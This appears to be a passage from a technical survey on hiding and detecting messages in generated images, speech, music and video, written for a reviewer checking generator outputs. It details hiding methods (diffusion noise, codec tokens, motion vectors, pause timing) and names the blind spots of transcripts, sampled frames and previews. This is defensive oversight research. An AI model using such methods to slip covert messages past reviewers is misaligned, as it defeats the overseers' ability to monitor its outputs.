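It is hard to say which watermark is most robust. *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* argues that published rankings depend on the generator, the number of inversion steps, whether the developer uses a prompt, and several other settings.

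None of these marks proves where a picture came from. In a watermark-removal competition at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, the winning team erased about 95% of the marks with little visible damage. Gunn and colleagues found that existing removal methods defeated their own watermark only by noticeably harming the picture, but new attacks may do better. Marks can also be forged, so a valid one can appear on a picture that the developer's system never made. Müller and colleagues showed in 2025 that someone with a single watermarked picture and an unrelated diffusion model could copy Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading marks onto other images, including real photographs.

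### What routine marking means for a reviewer

Hidden signals in generated images are now common. Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with SynthID by late 2025. Developers can also put a signed label in a file's metadata, but Guan and colleagues point out that users can strip it and platforms may discard it when they re-encode an upload. Developers therefore have a reason to mark the image itself.

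Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generators to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable form, so that software can recognise them as artificial. It doesn't require the mark to be an invisible watermark. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty applies from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission later proposed a longer deadline for generators already on the market by that date.

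Because these watermarks are so common, a detector may flag an image for a harmless reason. NS-DSer might well flag Tree-Ring images because their noise isn't normally distributed. The 256 bits of a Gaussian Shading watermark could hold an account number or a stolen password, and once encrypted, the two look alike to anyone without the key.

A reviewer can narrow down why a detector flagged a picture by finding out which marks the generator adds and asking the developer to read them. If the developer finds only the expected account number, that mark probably explains the detector's result. The picture could still contain a second message, because someone could have hidden data in the pixels after the developer's system produced the picture.

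The reviewer should also ask who chose the initial noise. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can set every number in the noise. Many online services choose the noise themselves and give the user at most a *seed*, a short number from which the program calculates all the others. A user who can't set the noise directly could still use the trial-and-error method of Hopper and colleagues, but could hide only a few bits per picture that way.

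## What can generated speech and music carry unheard?

A sound file can contain two kinds of sound that people don't hear. One is outside the range of human hearing, which ends at about 20,000 hertz for young adults. The other is within that range but too faint to notice, usually because louder sound masks it. The file's sampling rate often rules out the first kind, but it is little help in determining whether the second is present.

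### What the sampling rate rules out

According to the sampling theorem, a file with f samples per second can represent only frequencies below f/2, because each cycle of a wave needs more than two samples. At 24,000 samples per second, the limit is 12,000 hertz. A tone at 15,000 hertz would give the same samples as a tone at 9,000 hertz, so the file cannot store it.

| Samples per second | Highest frequency | Room above 20,000 hertz |
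|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (ordinary telephone speech) | 4,000 hertz | None |
| 24,000 (many speech generators) | 12,000 hertz | None |
| 44,100 (compact disc) | 22,050 hertz | 2,050 hertz |
| 96,000 (studio recording) | 48,000 hertz | 28,000 hertz |

If a generator produces audio at 24,000 samples per second but the file is saved at 48,000, the band above 12,000 hertz should be almost empty. A strong signal there came from a later step, such as careless conversion or deliberate hiding of data. Sounds below 20 hertz fit into any file, but that band is too narrow to carry much data.

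Other sounds can mask a hidden signal even at frequencies people hear well. AudioSeal and WavMark, two watermarks for speech, work at 16,000 samples per second, so their signals lie below 8,000 hertz. In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026), 26 people compared marked speech with the original on a scale from −3 to 3. The average difference was −0.14 for AudioSeal and −0.29 for WavMark, with margins of error above 0.4, so the listeners showed no clear preference.

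### Five ways to hide data in sound

The simplest way to hide a message in audio is to replace the last bit of every sample. Ten seconds of mono audio at 44,100 samples per second can hold 441,000 bits this way, or about 55 kilobytes. Lossy compression destroys the message. In *FGAS*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested four more careful methods that also make tiny changes to samples. After MP3 compression, even at the high rate of 256 kilobits per second, the receiver read about 50% of the bits correctly, no better than guessing.

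Echo hiding adds a faint copy of the sound about a thousandth of a second later. One delay stands for 0 and a slightly different delay for 1. People hear such a short echo as part of the sound's character. Phase coding shifts where in its cycle a wave starts, which people notice much less than a change in the wave's strength.

Spread spectrum uses the key to produce a long random pattern of +1s and −1s. The sender adds a very faint version of it to the recording for a 1 and subtracts it for a 0. The receiver multiplies the recording by the same pattern and adds up the results. The music's contributions mostly cancel, but the pattern's all have the same sign. For a pattern of strength a over n samples of music with standard deviation σ, the total stands out from the random variation by

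a × √n / σ

Suppose the pattern is 1% as strong as the music. Over one second, or 44,100 samples, the result is 2.1, and the receiver misreads about 1.8% of bits. Over four seconds it is 4.2, and the receiver misreads about one bit in 75,000. This calculation assumes that samples are independent, which real ones aren't, but it shows why spread spectrum is slow but robust. Its weakness is timing, because even a small change of speed puts the pattern out of step with the recording.

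The newest methods use *neural codecs*, networks that compress sound into a series of numbers called tokens. Many speech and music generators choose these tokens one after another, much as a language model chooses words, and a sender can hide information by steering the choices. *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) uses this approach to watermark the output of four such generators, including Moshi and MusicGen.

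The codec's bit rate limits how much data can be hidden in the tokens. Juvela's version of the Descript Audio Codec (DAC) describes each second in 75 steps of 32 tokens, and each token has 1,024 possible values, or 10 bits, for a total of 24,000 bits per second. Mimi, the codec in Moshi, uses only 1,100 bits per second, so ten seconds can hide at most 11,000 bits. The real limit is much lower because the generator is much more likely to choose some tokens than others. The receiver also has to convert the sound back into tokens, and some may differ from the originals.

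| Family | Typical payload | After MP3 or a streaming codec | After replay through a loudspeaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest bits | Up to 44,100 bits per second | Lost | Lost |
| Echo | A few to a few dozen bits per second | Often readable | Unreliable, because the room adds echoes |
| Phase | A few to a few dozen bits per second | Partly readable | Unreliable, because the room shifts phases |
| Spread spectrum | A few bits per second | Usually readable | Sometimes readable at close range |
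| Codec tokens | Less than the codec's bit rate | Depends on how many tokens change | Uncertain |

The middle three rows are rough, because a sender can always trade payload for strength.

### Messages in the generation process

A sender who controls an audio generator can hide a message while the sound is being generated, rather than altering finished sound. *Distribution-Preserving Steganography Based on Text-to-Speech Generative Models* proposed this for synthetic speech in 2018. *SparSamp* (2025) does it with WaveRNN by using the encrypted message to determine the random numbers that select each audio sample. The receiver has to recalculate the probabilities from the earlier samples, and compression changes those samples, so it is likely to garble the message.

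Hiding the message in a diffusion model's initial noise works much better after compression. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PRoADS*, used EzAudio, a model that generates everyday sounds from text descriptions. They put 57,344 bits, or about 7 kilobytes, into each ten-second clip at 24,000 samples per second. The receiver recovers the noise by inversion, with extra calculations that repeatedly correct the estimate. The table compares the share of wrong bits with that of three image methods adapted to the same generator:

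| Method | Before compression | After 64-kilobit MP3 | After 64-kilobit AAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRoADS | 0.09% | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.11% | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.44% | 2.22% | 2.58% |
| Yang and colleagues | 6.55% | 8.31% | 9.57% |

An error rate of 0.15% means about 86 wrong bits per clip. Ideal error correction would take up less than 2% of the payload if the errors were evenly spread. The ten-second MP3 is 640,000 bits long, so the hidden message is about 9% as long as the file. By comparison, the version of FGAS designed to survive compression hid 1,600 bits per second in existing recordings. After the same MP3 compression, the receiver read 88.75% of those bits correctly and needed the original recording to do so.

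Yan, Li and colleagues did not test PRoADS against any detector. They rely on a proof by Hu and colleagues that the noise follows a normal distribution. Levecque and colleagues later found that Hu's image scheme has a flaw because it gives every noise vector the same length. PRoADS mixes its bits in a similar way, so it may well have the same flaw, although the ordinary noise in its unused positions would partly hide it.

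Better inversion could also help a warden who has the generator, although it takes 106 seconds per clip.

### Audio watermarks

Developers of speech and music generators also add hidden signals to their output. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024) introduced AudioSeal, which trains one network to add the mark and another to detect it at every sample, so it can find a few seconds of synthetic speech inside a longer genuine recording. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains that the training includes a penalty based on masking, so that louder sound hides the mark. The payloads are tiny; *CRAW* (2026) lists 16 bits for AudioSeal and WavMark, 10 for Timbre and 20 for AWARE.

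Google DeepMind (2023) described SynthID's audio watermark when it released the music generator Lyria. SynthID converts the sound into a spectrogram and adds the watermark to it. The company designed the watermark to survive added noise, MP3 compression and changes in speed. OpenAI, ElevenLabs and Kakao agreed in May 2026 to adopt SynthID, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Eleven Labs, And More To Adopt Google's SynthID Watermarking Technology* (2026).

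Google opened its website for checking SynthID watermarks to everyone on 7 October 2026. Mynavi News' *AI生成コンテンツの“透かし”をWebで確認 Google「SynthID Detector」一般公開* (2026) reports that Google has watermarked the equivalent of 240,000 years of audio. The site accepts common formats such as MP3 and WAV and shows which segments carry the watermark. Tom's Guide's *Google just launched a free AI detector for music, videos, and images* points out that a recording without the watermark may still be AI-generated, because many generators don't use SynthID.

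Independent tests show that good watermarks survive ordinary compression but often fail after a neural codec. Juvela set each detector to a 1% false alarm rate and measured how many marked clips it found:

| Processing | AudioSeal | WavMark | Juvela's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 96.8% |
| MP3, 32 kilobits per second | 100% | 100% | 87.2% |
| Opus, 32 kilobits per second | 100% | 100% | 92.4% |
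| DAC | 100% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Mimi | 1.3% | 0.2% | 83.6% |
| SNAC | 1.0% | 1.1% | 80.0% |
| NanoCodec | 0.9% | 0.4% | 77.2% |

AudioSeal and WavMark did no better than chance after the audio passed through the last three codecs. These codecs describe speech in 1,000 to 1,900 bits per second and generate a new waveform from that description, so they tend to remove a faint signal that contributes nothing to the voice. Juvela included Mimi and SNAC in the training of the third watermark, which probably forced it into parts of the sound that such codecs keep.

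Other tests show the same general pattern but disagree on some codecs. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), AudioSeal survived MP3 and AAC in every clip, but WavMark failed completely after DAC, which it had survived almost perfectly in Juvela's test. *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction* (2026) reports that AudioSeal scored perfectly after MP3 but failed after Opus. Differences in codec settings and in the rule for counting a mark as found may explain these conflicts, so a claim that a mark "survives Opus" means little unless it specifies both.

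Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested nine watermarks against 22 kinds of distortion, and none survived them all. Changing the pitch made every mark nearly unreadable while the sound stayed good. They also played marked clips through a laptop's loudspeaker and re-recorded them. At half a metre, only WavMark and Timbre remained clearly readable, and at 2.5 and 5 metres most marks were read with close to chance accuracy. This test used only five clips per watermark, so the distances are a rough guide.

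Public evidence on SynthID for speech is thinner. *ScrambleMark* (2026), a study of watermark removal, reports success against three commercial systems, including SynthID.

*The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) argues that detectors of fake speech may learn to treat a watermark as a sign that speech is fake, so adding one to a genuine recording could make it look synthetic. Its test adds watermarks to real speech and to synthetic speech that had none, so any change in a clip's detector score must come from the watermark.

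### How well do audio detectors work?

Older audio detectors calculate statistics that people chose in advance. *Universal Audio Steganalysis Based on Calibration and Reversed Frequency Resolution* (Ghasemzadeh and Arjmandi, 2017) describes a detector that hides new data in the file under test and compares the file's statistics before and after. This gives the detector a reference point when it has no clean copy. The statistics also concentrate on features of sound that human hearing resolves poorly, where a sender has most reason to hide data.

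Newer detectors are neural networks that learn which statistics to use. Yan, Cheng and colleagues compared two of these, ChenNet and LinNet, with TMF, which uses hand-picked statistics. The next table gives the error rates of LinNet and TMF on one-second clips of recorded speech, where an error rate of 50% is no better than guessing. The clips have 16,000 samples per second, and the payloads are 1,600 and 16,000 bits per clip.

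| Hiding method | LinNet, 0.1 bits per sample | LinNet, 1 bit per sample | TMF, 0.1 bits per sample | TMF, 1 bit per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 38.6% | 14.3% | 45.3% | 19.9% |
| ACC | 45.8% | 20.9% | 47.7% | 31.1% |
| IAA | 44.2% | 29.8% | 49.4% | 39.2% |
| GAIE-MAS | 46.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 41.5% |

The network did better in most cases, but both detectors were weak at the smaller payload. GAIE-MAS, which avoids changes in the quietest parts of a recording, was hard to detect even at one bit per sample.

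Detectors have done better on internet telephone calls. A telephone codec describes each short stretch of speech by choosing entries from fixed tables. Some hiding methods change these choices, which disturbs the usual relation between one choice and the next. *Efficient Streaming Voice Steganalysis in Challenging Detection Scenarios* (2024) reports 79% detection accuracy against one such method when the sender used a tenth of the available places, and 99.99% when the sender used them all. Against a second method, accuracy rose from 62% to 98%.

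False alarms remain a problem when the payload is small. The network in *Real-Time Steganalysis for Stream Media Based on Multi-channel Convolutional Sliding Windows* (2019) was 83% accurate on ten-second clips that used a tenth of the possible hiding places, compared with 52% to 60% for older detectors. However, it also flagged 10.5% of clean clips.

These results don't carry over directly to synthetic speech. All three detectors in the FGAS comparison were trained on recordings, which contain room and microphone noise that a generator may not reproduce. LinNet's error was only 27.7% at the smaller payload against Hifi-Stego, a neural method in the same comparison, but Hifi-Stego changes the sound far more than the other methods do, with a PSNR of about 27 decibels against roughly 100. LinNet may have detected the reprocessing, as pixel-based detectors recognised generated images in Zhu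 and colleagues' tests. A fair test would compare stego outputs with ordinary outputs from the same speech generator.

Audio steganalysis has generally followed image steganalysis. In 2017, Ghasemzadeh and Arjmandi wrote that techniques standard for images had received too little attention in audio. Much of the later work concerns telephone codecs. *Hierarchical Graph Neural Network for Compressed Speech Steganalysis* (2025), for example, still uses G.729A, a variant of a telephone codec from the 1990s. Detectors for generated images can already invert the generator and examine the noise, and in audio, an obvious next step is to try the same approach on PRoADS.

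### What a transcript leaves out

A reviewer who reads a transcript sees only the words. Ten seconds of speech at 150 words per minute contains 25 words, or about 150 bytes of text. A speech generator that matched the capacity PRoADS achieved for everyday sounds could hide nearly 50 times as much data in the same clip without changing the transcript.

The transcript also leaves out audible details such as the length of pauses, the rise and fall of the voice, and background sounds. A sender could use short pauses for 0 and slightly longer ones for 1. Ten pauses a minute would carry only ten bits, but the message would survive MP3 compression, a neural codec and replay across a room. A listener would hear the pauses but probably wouldn't suspect a message. Speech recognition software usually produces the transcript, and an attack on that software can make even the words wrong.

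## How much more can a generated video carry?

Ten seconds of video at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels (1080p) and 24 frames per second has 240 frames. Each frame has 6,220,800 colour values, so the clip has about 1.49 billion. At one hidden bit per value, the clip could hold 187 megabytes, about 475 times as much as a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture.

People rarely send video uncompressed, because the clip would take up 1.49 gigabytes. At 10 megabits per second, the compressed clip is only 12.5 megabytes. A hidden payload cannot be larger than the file, so the limit is 100 million bits, or about one for every 15 colour values. The practical limit is lower because the same bits also have to encode a video that looks normal.

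### The encoder's choices

Video compression relies mainly on the similarity between frames. H.264, a widely used standard, divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. For most blocks, the encoder looks for a similar patch in another frame and stores a *motion vector*, which gives the distance and direction to that patch. It stores the remaining difference as rounded coefficients, much as JPEG does. If the patch matches closely enough, the encoder skips the block and stores almost nothing.

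A sender who controls the encoder can hide data in these choices. If the best match for a block is 12 steps to the right, the sender could keep 12 to convey a 0 or use 13 to convey a 1. The coefficients make up for the slightly worse match, so viewers see almost no difference. A 1080p frame has 8,160 blocks, so one bit per block would come to about 245 kilobytes in ten seconds. The real figure is lower because skipped blocks have no stored vector and some frames don't use vectors at all.

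According to *Deep Learning for Steganalysis of Diverse Data Types* (2023), most video hiding methods change motion vectors. A sender can also hide data in how the encoder divides up blocks, how coarsely it rounds each one, or exactly when each frame appears. These messages are fragile because when a platform re-encodes an upload, its own encoder makes most of these choices again.

Changes to motion vectors also leave a trace. An ordinary encoder tries several vectors and keeps the one that works best, so a detector can check whether a neighbouring vector would have worked better. Too many second-best vectors suggest that someone has changed them. *Generalized Local Optimality for Video Steganalysis in Motion Vector Domain* (2021) develops this kind of test, and *A One-dimensional HEVC video steganalysis method* (2023) applies a related one to HEVC, the successor to H.264. *Motion Vector-Domain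 Video Steganalysis Exploiting Skipped Macroblocks* (2023) looks for evidence in the blocks that the encoder skipped.

### The soundtrack and the spoken words

The soundtrack can hold additional hidden data, about 7 kilobytes per ten-second clip in the PRoADS tests. A sender can also hide a message in the words people speak in the video. In *Steganography Beyond Space-Time with Chain of Multimodal AI*, Chang and Echizen (2025) transcribe the speech and have a language model paraphrase it, favoring words from a secret list. Other models then generate the new speech in a copy of the original voice and adjust the speaker's lips to match. Replacing the face or the voice shouldn't erase the message, because it is in the words.

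Chang and Echizen tried this on a nine-second speech by Claude Shannon. Someone with the key could distinguish 100 marked transcripts from 100 unmarked paraphrases with an AUC of 0.997. At one threshold, the test recognised 95% of the marked transcripts and wrongly flagged 3% of the unmarked ones. The test detects only whether the mark is present. To send data, the sender chooses one of several keys, and a choice among 16 keys would carry four bits.

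### Hiding data while the video is generated

Like an image generator, a video diffusion model starts from random noise, but it uses much more of it. Wan2.1, an open video generator from Alibaba, represents 81 frames of 832 by 480 pixels with about 2.1 million numbers, 128 times as many as early versions of Stable Diffusion use for a picture. Storing one bit in the sign of each number would hide about 262 kilobytes.

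Those bits are hard to read. Xiangkun Wang of the University of Science and Technology of China argues that methods based on the initial noise don't work for mainstream video generators, because the generators' sampling procedures are hard to reverse precisely and the network that compresses the frames loses information. But a watermark needs only a few bits and can tolerate many errors, so Wang's claim is too strong as a general rule. *VideoMark* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts a watermark in the initial noise of a video frame by frame. It is designed partly to survive the deletion of frames, which defeats many earlier video watermarks.

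*PSyDUCK* (Mahfuz, Channing and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for larger payloads that avoids recovering the noise. The sender and receiver run the same generator with the same key until it has almost finished. Each then produces two slightly different versions of the result. At each position used for the message, the sender takes the number from the first version to convey a 0 and from the second to convey a 1.

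For example, the two versions might have 0.42 and 0.47 at some position. If the receiver measures 0.46 in the video that arrives, the second version is closer, so the bit is a 1. To make this comparison, the receiver has to generate both versions again using the same model and settings as the sender.

*LD-RoViS* (NeurIPS 2025) and *SemVideoSte* (Meng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) use the same principle with Wan2.1. Both also leave out positions where the versions are too similar or where later processing would change the number too much. When Meng and colleagues stopped excluding positions that their transmission system damaged, the receiver read only about 57% of the bits correctly, down from more than 97%.

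### Measured payloads

*From Covert Hiding to Visual Editing* (Mao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes an older scheme that hides the message while a network replaces a face in an existing video. The table compares it with the three diffusion schemes.

| Scheme | Generator | Payload | Bits read correctly | Later processing tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Face-swapping network | 18 bits per frame | 96.7% | H.264 (96.3%), shrinking to half size (94.9%) |
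| Mahfuz and colleagues | Stable Video Diffusion | 256 to 768 bits per frame | 96.2% to 98.0% | None |
| *LD-RoViS* | Wan2.1 | About 12,000 bits per five-second clip | 99.2% | H.264, added noise, brightness changes |
| Meng and colleagues | Wan2.1 | About 2,200 to 2,300 bits per 81-frame clip | 97.2% to 99.6% | A neural frame codec with simulated radio noise |

These payloads are tiny compared with the files. The original versions of Stable Video Diffusion generate 14 or 25 frames, so Mahfuz and colleagues could hide at most about 2,400 bytes in a clip. *LD-RoViS* hides about 1,500 bytes in a five-second clip, enough for a long paragraph. That is less than six times what Bauer and colleagues hid in a single picture, although the clip has about 80 frames.

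Compression explains part of this. *LD-RoViS* uses fewer than 1% of the 2.1 million numbers, and Meng and colleagues use about 0.1%. The two papers' results differ by a factor of five on the same generator, probably because Meng and colleagues required the message to survive a harsher channel. Their figures don't show how well the message would survive H.264, because their codec compresses each frame separately, without motion vectors. Wang reports that *LD-RoViS* is strongly robust to H.264.

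The watermark in *LVMark* (2024) also survives well, with 99.16% of its bits correct after H.264 compression, cropping and the loss of some frames. It relies on coarse detail that changes slowly from frame to frame, which video compression tends to keep. Wang notes that when a sender edits finished frames, changes to coarse detail are easier to detect.

### Do more frames help the sender or the detector?

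If the sender doesn't know the exact distribution of covers, the square root law applies. With 240 frames instead of one, the sender can make about 15 times as many changes at the same risk of detection, which is about a fifteenth as many per frame.

This calculation treats frames as independent images, so it overestimates how much the sender can hide. If a dog lies still for a second, the same tuft of fur appears in the same place in 24 frames. The fur would hide a one-step change to a pixel in a photograph, but in a video the change is easier to detect because the previous frame predicts each pixel much better than the neighbouring pixels do. Compression makes changes even harder to hide, since skipped blocks are often exact copies from the previous frame, and any difference there is suspicious.

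A sender could avoid flicker by making the same change in every frame. The clip would then carry no more data than a single frame, but the detector could average the frames to make the hidden pattern clearer. Averaging 25 frames reduces unrelated variation to about a fifth of its level in a single frame.

If the sender knows the distribution exactly, the payload can grow in proportion to the length of the clip. But the method has to preserve the distribution of whole clips, including how the frames relate to each other. For example, repeating one pattern of signs in the initial noise of every frame could give the sender away, just as repeating a pattern across pictures can with Gaussian Shading.

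Small mistakes also add up faster in a video. Levecque and colleagues needed about 100 pictures to get useful evidence from the length of the noise vectors. One Wan2.1 clip contains as many noise values as 128 of those pictures, so a similar flaw might show up in a single clip if the warden could recover the noise equally well.

Mahfuz and colleagues prove that their method doesn't generally preserve the distribution if the two versions develop separately for two or more steps. Their counterexample is a generator that always makes one of two neighbouring values 1 and the other 0. The first version might be (1, 0) and the second (0, 1). To send the bits 0 and 1, the sender takes the first value from the first version and the second value from the second, which gives (1, 1), a pair the generator would never produce. If all the possibilities are equally likely, an impossible pair occurs a quarter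 of the time.

Real generators are less rigid, but tests on still images support the same conclusion. With two separate steps, image detectors did little better than guessing. With ten steps and about five times the payload, they were correct about 85% of the time. The video tests used no more than three steps.

Meng and colleagues make their two versions by changing how strongly the prompt guides the last step, which shifts the chosen numbers away from their normal values. In preliminary tests on eight prompts, a larger shift raised the share of correct bits from 98.56% to 99.87% but lowered the PSNR from 48.8 to 40.9 decibels.

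### Detectors on generated clips

A motion-vector detector is unlikely to find these messages because the sender hides the data before compression, and an ordinary encoder then computes the motion vectors as usual. Most video steganalysis research therefore doesn't directly address the new methods.

Mahfuz and colleagues instead tested individual frames with two image detectors, SRNet and SiaStegNet, whose detection rates were between 49.8% and 51.0%. Wang reports error rates of about 50% for three detectors on *LD-RoViS*. Meng and colleagues trained four image detectors on frames from 100 pairs of clips, each with and without a message:

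| Detector | Error rate per frame |
|---|---|
| LWENet | 49.96% |
| XuNet | 50.00% |
| SRNet | 49.93% |
| CovNet | 38.16% |

CovNet's result shows that the message leaves a trace, which the other three detectors may have failed to learn from 4,000 pairs of frames. The detection results therefore seem to be weaker evidence of secrecy than Meng and colleagues consider them. However, 4,000 isn't a multiple of 81, so frames from at least one clip must have been in both the training data and the other sets, which could have made detection look easier than it is.

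A detector that classifies 62% of single frames correctly could do much better on a whole clip. If all 81 frames gave independent evidence, and the detector erred equally often on frames with and without hidden data, a majority vote would misjudge only about 1.4% of clips. Frames from one clip resemble each other, so the real improvement would be smaller. If the 81 frames gave only as much evidence as nine independent ones, the error would be about 23%. Meng and colleagues report results only for single frames, so their results are little guide to how well hidden data in a whole clip would escape detection.

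None of these image detectors compares consecutive frames, although that comparison gives a warden the most extra evidence in video. Mao and colleagues, however, used three video steganalysis tools on their face-swapped clips. A natural next test for diffusion models would compare complete clips from the same generator with and without hidden messages, including how each small area changes over time.

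### What sampled frames and previews leave out

A reviewer who looks at one frame per second sees ten of the 240 frames in a ten-second clip. If the payload is in only ten frames, a random sample of ten misses all of them about 65% of the time. Each of those frames would carry more data, which would make the payload easier to detect if the reviewer examined one of them. Frames a second apart are also of little use for consistency checks, which work best on neighbouring frames. Checking short runs of consecutive frames from random points in the clip would be more useful for the same amount of work.

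A low-resolution preview loses different evidence, because shrinking a 1080p frame to 480 by 270 pixels averages each group of 16 pixels into one. Random changes of one step up or down mostly cancel out, leaving a typical change of a quarter of a step, and rounding removes much of the rest. The preview can therefore look clean to a detector while the full-size file contains a large payload. A more robust message may survive in the preview, since Mao and colleagues could read about 95% of their bits at half size.

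Screenshots and re-encoded previews do not contain the original motion vectors. A reviewer needs the sender's original file to check those vectors or the exact timing of the frames.

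## Which automated detectors can help a reviewer?

Image detectors remove most of the visible picture before they test for a hidden message, because the message is much fainter than the picture. A photo of a dog against a dark wall may span 200 brightness levels, while a hidden message changes each pixel by one level.

### How detectors remove the visible picture

A *high-pass filter* predicts each pixel from its neighbours and keeps only the error, called the *residual*. One simple filter averages the pixels to the left and right and subtracts the pixel itself. If three adjacent pixels have the values 100, 101 and 102, the residual in the middle is 0. If a payload changes the 101 to 102, the residual becomes −1. Chaumont gives a more complex filter that compares a pixel with its 24 nearest neighbours and cancels out flat or evenly shaded areas completely.

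Residuals in fur are large even without a payload, so a single large one is weak evidence. Detectors therefore measure how neighbouring residuals depend on each other. In a photograph they are related, partly because the camera's processing blends each pixel with those around it. A payload adds changes that don't follow this relationship, so some combinations of residuals become more common and others rarer.

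### From the chi-square test to rich models

Early detectors tested for the side effects of one hiding method. The chi-square test, which Andreas Westfeld and Andreas Pfitzmann published in 1999, targets least-significant-bit replacement. That method can turn 148 into 149 and 149 into 148, but it never turns 148 into 147. A random-looking payload that fills the image therefore makes 148 and 149 about equally common, and does the same to every other such pair. The test calculates

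χ² = Σ (n − e)² / e

where n is the number of pixels with a particular value and e is the average count for the pair. Suppose that 600 pixels in a clean image have the value 148 and 400 have the value 149. Then e is 500, and the pair adds 20 + 20 = 40 to the total. With a full payload, a pair typically adds about 1, so a very low total suggests a hidden message. The test misses methods that don't make the pairs equal.

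*Rich models* can detect many more hiding methods. The best known, the spatial rich model of 2012, applies dozens of high-pass filters to an image and rounds each filter output, called a residual, to one of five values. It then counts how often each combination of four neighbouring residuals occurs, which gives 34,671 numbers per image. A classifier trained on images with and without hidden data learns which of these numbers help tell the two apart.

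Rich models are still useful. *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* (2026) used one to detect networks that hide a whole picture inside another, with accuracy above 99% for every network except Baluja's (80%). Baluja's hidden pictures were also the hardest for Liu and colleagues to reveal.

### Neural networks

In 2015, a neural network first came close to the accuracy of rich models. According to Chaumont, most networks of the next few years still began with fixed high-pass filters. Yedroudj-Net, for example, takes 30 filters from the spatial rich model and passes the residuals through five blocks of learned filters. SRNet, published in 2018, has 11 blocks and learns all its filters from examples, so it needs more training data. Chaumont estimates that it needs over 15,000 pairs of cover and stego images, while 4,000 pairs can be enough for a network with fixed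 filters.

Most steganalysis networks also keep the image at full resolution for longer than object-recognition networks do. An object-recognition network often shrinks the image in its first few steps, because a dog is still recognisable at a quarter of the size, but shrinking usually makes a one-step change to a pixel's value undetectable.

### The ALASKA contests

Researchers used to test detectors mainly on uncompressed grey photographs from a few cameras, all processed the same way. The ALASKA contests used more varied images. In the first, which ended in March 2019, the winning team from Binghamton University missed 25.2% of the images with hidden data at a false alarm rate of 5%, according to ALASKA (2019). The second-placed team missed 51.6%.

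*ALASKA-2*, by Cogranne, Giboulot and Bas, describes the second contest, held in 2020. The contest's image collection contains 80,000 pictures from more than 40 cameras, including smartphones and tablets. Competitors had to detect data hidden in JPEG files by three different methods.

Nearly all the leading teams in the contest started with networks that already recognised objects and retrained them to detect payloads. Yousfi, Butora and colleagues compared this approach with SRNet in *ImageNet Pre-trained CNNs for JPEG Steganalysis*. The contest used a weighted AUC that gives more weight to detection at low false alarm rates. Guessing scores about 0.59 and a perfect detector scores 1. SRNet scored 0.923, and the best retrained network scored 0.939. Yousfi and colleagues suggest that the retrained networks had an advantage because they had already learned from over a million varied photographs,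 and modern hiding methods adapt their changes to the content.

Halving the resolution near the start of a network lowered the score far more when it was done by averaging neighbouring values. A small retrained network scored 0.935 when its first step kept the full resolution and 0.921 when that step halved it. When the researchers halved the resolution by averaging instead, the score fell to 0.845, because averaging suppresses fine detail. Yousfi and colleagues' final entry, which combined many detectors, scored only slightly higher on the contest's hidden test images than one of their best single networks (0.932 compared with 0.926).

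### Results from 2026

An, Kim and colleagues (2026, *PENet+*) trained detectors on 4,000 covers from the second contest's collection and their stego versions, then tested them on 19,000 other covers and their stego versions. The table shows the accuracy of the best configuration for each hiding method.

| Hiding method | Larger payload | Half that payload |
|---|---|---|
| nsF5 | 94.8% | 79.1% |
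| J-UNIWARD | 93.6% | 84.7% |
| UERD | 88.5% | 79.7% |

These figures come from the best of several configurations, so they slightly overstate the detector's accuracy. Over three training runs, the J-UNIWARD result at the larger payload averaged 92.0%. The configuration that did best on nsF5 reached only 85.5% on J-UNIWARD, so a reviewer who doesn't know the hiding method can't expect the best figure in every row. The practical gain is less computation, as the detector needs about 3 to 6 billion calculations per image in these configurations, compared with 67 billion for its predecessor.

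All of these covers are camera photographs. A company that runs its own image generator can produce as many clean images as it needs, use public methods to hide payloads in copies, and train a detector on both. *Stego Battlefield* found that detection was nearly perfect when the test images resembled the training images, but unfamiliar images caused serious problems. *Moving Steganography and Steganalysis from the Laboratory into the Real World* warns that most published results apply "in laboratory conditions".

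### What a detector needs to know

The most suitable detector depends on what the reviewer already has:

| What the reviewer has | Possible test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The hiding method | A test for its side effects, such as the chi-square test | Misses other methods |
| Examples of the method's output | A trained classifier, such as SRNet | The examples may not resemble the images under review |
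| The generator | Inversion and a test of the recovered noise | Misses messages that leave the noise distribution unchanged |
| The original output | Subtraction of one image from the other | Misses messages that the original already contains |
| None of these | A classifier trained on other methods | Its error rate is unknown |

Knowing the hiding method can also help a reviewer judge how reliable a classifier is. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías (2019), in *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis*, assume the reviewer knows the method and the approximate payload, but not the key. They hide a random message in a copy of each suspicious image. One classifier tests whether the original contains a message, and a second tests whether the copy contains one message or two. If the first detects no message and the second detects two, at least one of them is wrong.

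Lerch-Hostalot and Megías assume that the classifier guesses on images it cannot handle, and that half of those guesses are right. If the answers are inconsistent for 40% of a batch, the classifier is probably wrong on about 20%. The estimate doesn't require knowing which images contain messages, but it can be too low because the answers may be consistent for an image that both classifiers misjudge.

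A reviewer may not need many examples to retrain a detector. *StegGNN* (2026), which proposes a new hiding method, retrained the detector SRNet on different numbers of examples and found that it needed at least 100 pairs to exceed 95% accuracy. Anyone with a copy of the sender's software can make 100 pairs quickly. The paper treats the requirement as an obstacle for the detector, which it is if the software is private.

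Detectors work better when they can compare an image with the original output. In *When Do Covert Channels Emerge?*, a 2026 workshop paper, detectors that compared images with a clean reference reached an AUC of 1.00, while those that had only the pixels reached 0.61.

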